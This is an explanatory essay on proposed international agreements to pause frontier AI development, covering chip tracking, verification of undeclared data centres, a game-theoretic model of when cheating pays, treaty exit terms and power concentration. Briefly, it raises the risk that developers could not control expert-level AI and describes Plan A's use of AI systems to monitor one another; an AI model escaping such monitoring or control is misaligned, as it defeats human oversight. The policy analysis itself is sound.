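Since inspectors have no reliable test for whether an AI model is dangerous, most proposals for an agreement limit what goes into developing a model. A developer needs thousands of specialised chips, data centres to house them, a long computation called a training run, and researchers who know how to improve the methods. Chips are the easiest of these to track because they are expensive physical objects and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Research is the hardest to track because people can remember a new method and take it elsewhere.

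### What inspectors could check

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines three kinds of nuclear verification. States detect nuclear tests with sensors, including a network of 300 stations. The United States and the Soviet Union at first checked limits on missiles with satellites, and later also exchanged lists of weapons and visited each other's bases. To stop the spread of nuclear weapons, states declare their nuclear material, inspectors check the accounts, and intelligence agencies pass on tips about undeclared sites.

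Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type. An earlier, weaker system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons focused on declared sites, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite it. This record is encouraging but limited. The strongest systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record would not include violations that nobody discovered.

Baker considered rules on large AI training runs, with mechanisms built into the chips to help check compliance. Chip owners would worry about spying and sabotage, inspections would cost money, and governments would lack the necessary laws and precedents. Baker concluded that preparation could reduce each problem to a level that nuclear negotiators had managed. Engineers would need ways to inspect a chip without exposing the secrets on it. Governments could start with a small inspection system and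 expand it, much as the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. But the chip mechanisms still needed research, and governments would have to fear AI enough to accept drawbacks similar to those of nuclear inspections.

Later proposals are more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations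 to train.

The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many organisations besides the largest AI companies. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms might later show whether a chip was training a new model or only running a finished one, so inspectors could visit less often.

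States could track new chips fairly easily while so few factories make them, but many existing chips have already changed hands. The AI Futures Project believes that sales records and the size of data centres would reveal 98.5 per cent of them, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the group's proposal for an American–Chinese agreement.

The remaining chips are a problem because a government can show inspectors the data centres it has declared, but cannot so easily show that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses this as the problem of verifying a negative. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that states may refuse to open military sites whether or not they are hiding anything there. The think tank IFP therefore recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without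 a rival's cooperation.

Scher and colleagues would enforce limits on research by focusing on the people able to advance the frontier of AI, who they estimate number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would interview these people, encourage whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Barnett points out that a government could hardly recruit many leading researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing. Even so, enforcing limits on research is probably the weakest part of the scheme, because a small team could make an important discovery without a large data centre.

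### How long a pause could hold

A pause can last only while each country has time to respond to a breakout, in which the other returns to full-speed development. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how much response time two countries would have during a 36-month pause in which both stop improving AI but continue safety research.

The calculation starts with how quickly a follower could catch a leader that stands still. Let *G* be the gap in capability, *a* the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by copying. If these rates stay constant, the follower needs

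ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ

months. If copying initially supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, this is about twice the original lead, which is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months in Gan's scenario.

The gap stays the same during the pause, but each country's computing power still doubles every six months. A follower that secretly restarts research one year into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that restarts after two years needs 5.7 months. If the leader can restart immediately, it has that long to respond.

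Gan then asks whether cheating would pay. In the main example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a race at 1, a breakout that its rival fails to answer at 3.2, and waiting while its rival breaks out at 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a country that catches its rival in time restarts its own programme, and both get 1. If *q* is the chance of being caught, a cheat expects

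3.2 − 2.2*q*

which is less than 2.5 once *q* exceeds 32 per cent.

If monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of catching a cheat within *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). That chance reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is 0.383, so halving the window doubles the *m* needed to reach it.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and pausing instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest window that still allows an agreement is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

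| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement, even though the follower looks no closer than before.

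The agreement lasts longer if both countries also promise to do the same safety research and can verify it. That makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for monitoring. In Gan's example, cooperation then holds until month 25.5.

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. By then, too little of the pause remains for a secret programme to catch up before it ends, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start at all. Slow decisions also shorten the agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

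In Gan's model, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would still escape detection about two times in three. A government that wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching its rival would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. That monitoring would cost 5.2 in the model's units, while the whole agreement is worth 1.5. Gan assumes that a rival will weigh the risks before cheating, but a defence ministry may want protection from one that doesn't.

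### Closer rivals and uncertain dates

These dates assume a clear leader. If the follower is still six months behind but gets only 41 per cent of its initial progress from copying, instead of 81, it catches up in 7.6 months and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. If the follower keeps pace without copying, it needs six months to catch up, and no agreement can start unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

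When two countries are exactly level, either can take the lead immediately by cheating. How long an agreement can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress made in the first six months of a full-speed takeoff, an agreement is impossible at Gan's usual cost of monitoring. If it equals the first 12 months' progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4, and if it equals the first 18 months' progress, until month 22.8.

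The agreement also ends sooner if the leader is confident of winning. If both sides expect the leader to end a race with 55 per cent of the control over AI rather than half, the follower gains less from the pause, and cooperation fails after month 10.8.

Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United States leads China by around seven months. China also has less computing power, so Gan's main example fits the two countries better than the case of exact equals does. That would change if China came to rely more on its own research and chips.

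Gan says the dates result from chosen inputs. The values each country places on the pause and the race are invented, and they imply less danger than the paper's takeoff scenario, in which racing carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A leader facing that risk would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible for the first 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the agreement lasts about three days at the usual cost of monitoring.

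Gan also assumes that a follower gains something important as soon as it passes the paused leader. In a simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does pass the leader. But if the leader restarts when the 36-month pause ends, the leader still finishes the takeoff first, because the follower has no one left to copy and does research much more slowly. The response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps because the follower can exploit it before the leader recovers.

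The shrinking window is better supported than any of the dates, but it still assumes that a cheat can use the chips that accumulate during the pause. *Introducing Plan A* instead describes the two governments jointly controlling the supply of new chips. A secret project would then have only the 1.5 per cent it had hidden at the start, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the secret project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The group acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects in *Additional research for Plan A*, and says its members had different intuitions about them.

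These two calculations measure different things, since catching up with a paused rival is easier than gaining a decisive advantage. But together they suggest that keeping new chips out of secret projects matters as much as finding the projects. A government could also seize its own monitored data centres and restart openly, which would be much faster than using hidden chips, but the other side would know at once.

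Even a pause that holds may achieve little if neither country can end the danger from the other's AI afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to complete its takeoff can end that danger. If the other country's takeoff has to run its course too, the same pause lowers it only from 99 to 79 per cent.

### How a pause would start and end

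The AI Futures Project published its Plan A in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and want to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan is written as a story, but the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

In the story, a series of alarming AI systems convinces the American government that it cannot control the race, and in 2029 it reaches an agreement with China. Both countries move their chips into data centres that the other can audit. They gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability, then stop in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts. For about five years they use these systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

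The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop development much earlier, before any system could automate AI research. Finke assumes a similar cap on computing power and focuses on how the restrictions should end.

| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Alarming AI systems in the late 2020s | Leaders accept that the danger is extreme, though smaller steps can start earlier | NATO countries and China agree to sign |
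| **Scope** | Audited data centres, a shared capability ceiling, open research | No training above 10²⁴ operations, limits on research | A cap on computing power per training run |
| **Enforcement** | Each government audits the other's data centres, and both control the supply of new chips | Sanctions and export controls, with disruption of AI projects as a last resort | Mainly damage to a violator's reputation |
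| **Exit** | Around 2040, once researchers are confident that AI is safe | No date, but conditions such as years of success in alignment research | After five years, with a possible two-year extension |

The largest disagreement is over whether to build expert-level AI before pausing. Plan A needs these systems to do the equivalent of tens of billions of years of research. It would keep them in secure data centres, with AI systems from other companies and countries monitoring everything they did. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems could solve the problem quickly, or that developers could be confident of controlling them.

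Verification is another reason to stop earlier. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may need only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to worry about every small group of chips that could run a stolen copy. That problem would remain even if the expert systems were trustworthy researchers.

The designs also treat research differently. Scher and colleagues would restrict it, while Plan A would make it public. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the plan, supports publication because it would help people identify dangerous developments and stop them. But a hidden project could also use anything researchers publish.

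Finke reviewed the exit terms of several arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies how the parties would know that the treaty had achieved its purpose. The terms mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to withdraw from the treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other members still dispute whether it legally did.

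For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

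A deadline is easy to verify, but it may have little to do with whether AI has become safe. Finke also warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend the time preparing to restart. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by setting no end date, but a country that sees no way out may be less willing to join and more tempted to cheat.

Finke's term and Plan A's pause are both five years, longer than the three years Gan considered. To last that long in Gan's model, an agreement would need monitoring standards that tighten over time or some other safeguard. A further problem with Finke's cap is that capabilities could keep improving through better data and algorithms.

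Critics of Plan A think it says too little about politics. The forum essay *AI 2040* questions whether the plan is really a deal and objects that it has no decision procedures. This is a serious gap because the plan requires two rival governments to keep raising the same ceiling together. They need a way to decide when to raise it and what happens if only one of them thinks the next step is safe.

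Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot solve the commitment problem, because it gives a country no reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Friedman adds that even a supposedly trustless system requires each side to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the initial declarations of computing power. The objection about commitment is strongest against a pause that lets one country gain power by permitted means. Plan A partly answers it by having both countries also monitor AI-driven economic growth, but this would require far more extensive inspections.

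A pause could also make a later race faster. At the rate of growth Gan assumes, each country would have 64 times as much computing power after 36 months, which it could use if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues consider a more drastic design that would decommission existing chips and the supply chain behind them. A country that broke the agreement might then take a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence, giving others much longer to intervene. They chose a more permissive design so that people could keep using existing AI.

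### Losing the ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments that are not ready to limit AI today could lose the option to do so later. Chips could spread too widely to track, or developers could learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips or across many small sites. Someone could build a dangerous model before any limits existed. Limits could also become politically impossible if economies came to depend on rapid AI progress or AI companies grew powerful enough to block restrictions.

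Barnett considers some of these changes much easier to reverse than others. A state that refuses inspections may change its mind, and a government can resist company lobbying. Widely scattered chips would be difficult to collect. Reversing algorithmic progress or getting rid of a dangerous model would be almost impossible. The files for a leading open model take up only about a terabyte, and a developer has no reliable way to prove that it has deleted every copy.

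Algorithmic progress is the most serious technical objection to any limit on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in less than 14 months at the faster one. The draft treaty would then allow anyone to train, without approval, a model it had originally banned.

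Scher and colleagues reply that this is why their agreement restricts research as well as chips. They also want states to be able to lower the thresholds, which would help for a time, but each reduction would bring more small sites under inspection. They accept that if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and say that monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. The agreement therefore depends on how well the research restrictions work. If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviewing human researchers would be of little use.

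Nobody knows how close these points of no return are, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to transmit their location, and keep chip production concentrated in a few places. They would also develop monitoring technology, require AI companies to report what their systems can do, and begin sharing information with rivals.

Uncertainty about the deadline is not evidence that it is near, but it is a reason to make preparations that impose little burden and would remain useful if the danger turned out to be small. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly recommends that governments develop verification technology so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. Chips that constantly report their location are harder to justify this way, because their owners would have to accept permanent surveillance before any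 government had decided to limit AI.

### Outsiders, power and lost benefits

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both stopped, the next developer would probably reach their level within a couple of years. They expect the two countries to persuade most others to join by offering security and access to AI, and to pressure the rest with sanctions and export controls. If these measures failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project.

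Export controls are a plausible tool while so few companies can make advanced chips. Disruption is much riskier because, as with the proposals for deterrence by sabotage, it is unclear whether members could detect a project in time and stop it without starting a war. A small country with few chips would be easier to stop than a nuclear power. Given the estimate of a couple of years, members also could not wait until late in a long pause to deal with outsiders.

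An agreement strong enough to stop superintelligence could also give governments dangerous powers. They would track chips and monitor training runs and researchers. Under the draft treaty, an executive council, initially only the United States and China, would decide how the restrictions changed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but consider the alternative worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could control a superintelligence. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control. Their reply is good if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it, but if it is decades away, governments would gain these powers long before the danger they were meant to prevent.

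Plan A tries to avoid concentrated power by spreading AI across more companies and countries, but its ending raises that concern again. *Introducing Plan A* says that around 2040, once researchers are very certain that AI is aligned, governments would let it control such things as nuclear missiles, so that no leader could launch them without good reason. Yet human control of nuclear weapons is one of the few limits on AI that the United States and China have already endorsed.

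Slower development would also delay whatever good AI could do. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and let developers build specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but not more capable general models. Plan A would give up much less. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a mid-2030s America in which rapid growth continues and only 8 per cent of people are in paid work. These benefits would come from the expert-level systems that Scher and colleagues want to prevent, so supporters of their more cautious agreement have to justify a larger loss.

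The size of the loss depends on what AI would otherwise have achieved and how likely it was to end in disaster. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that its case fails if AI is on course for only modest improvements by the 2040s. Because AI might help prevent other dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, the paper favours a delay of decades at most. Scher and colleagues would accept a longer delay if alignment proved very hard.

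Neither group predicts that governments will adopt its plan, though the AI Futures Project considers Plan A plausible enough to aim for. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist and propose building up to the full treaty in stages, starting with measures that increase openness and confidence.
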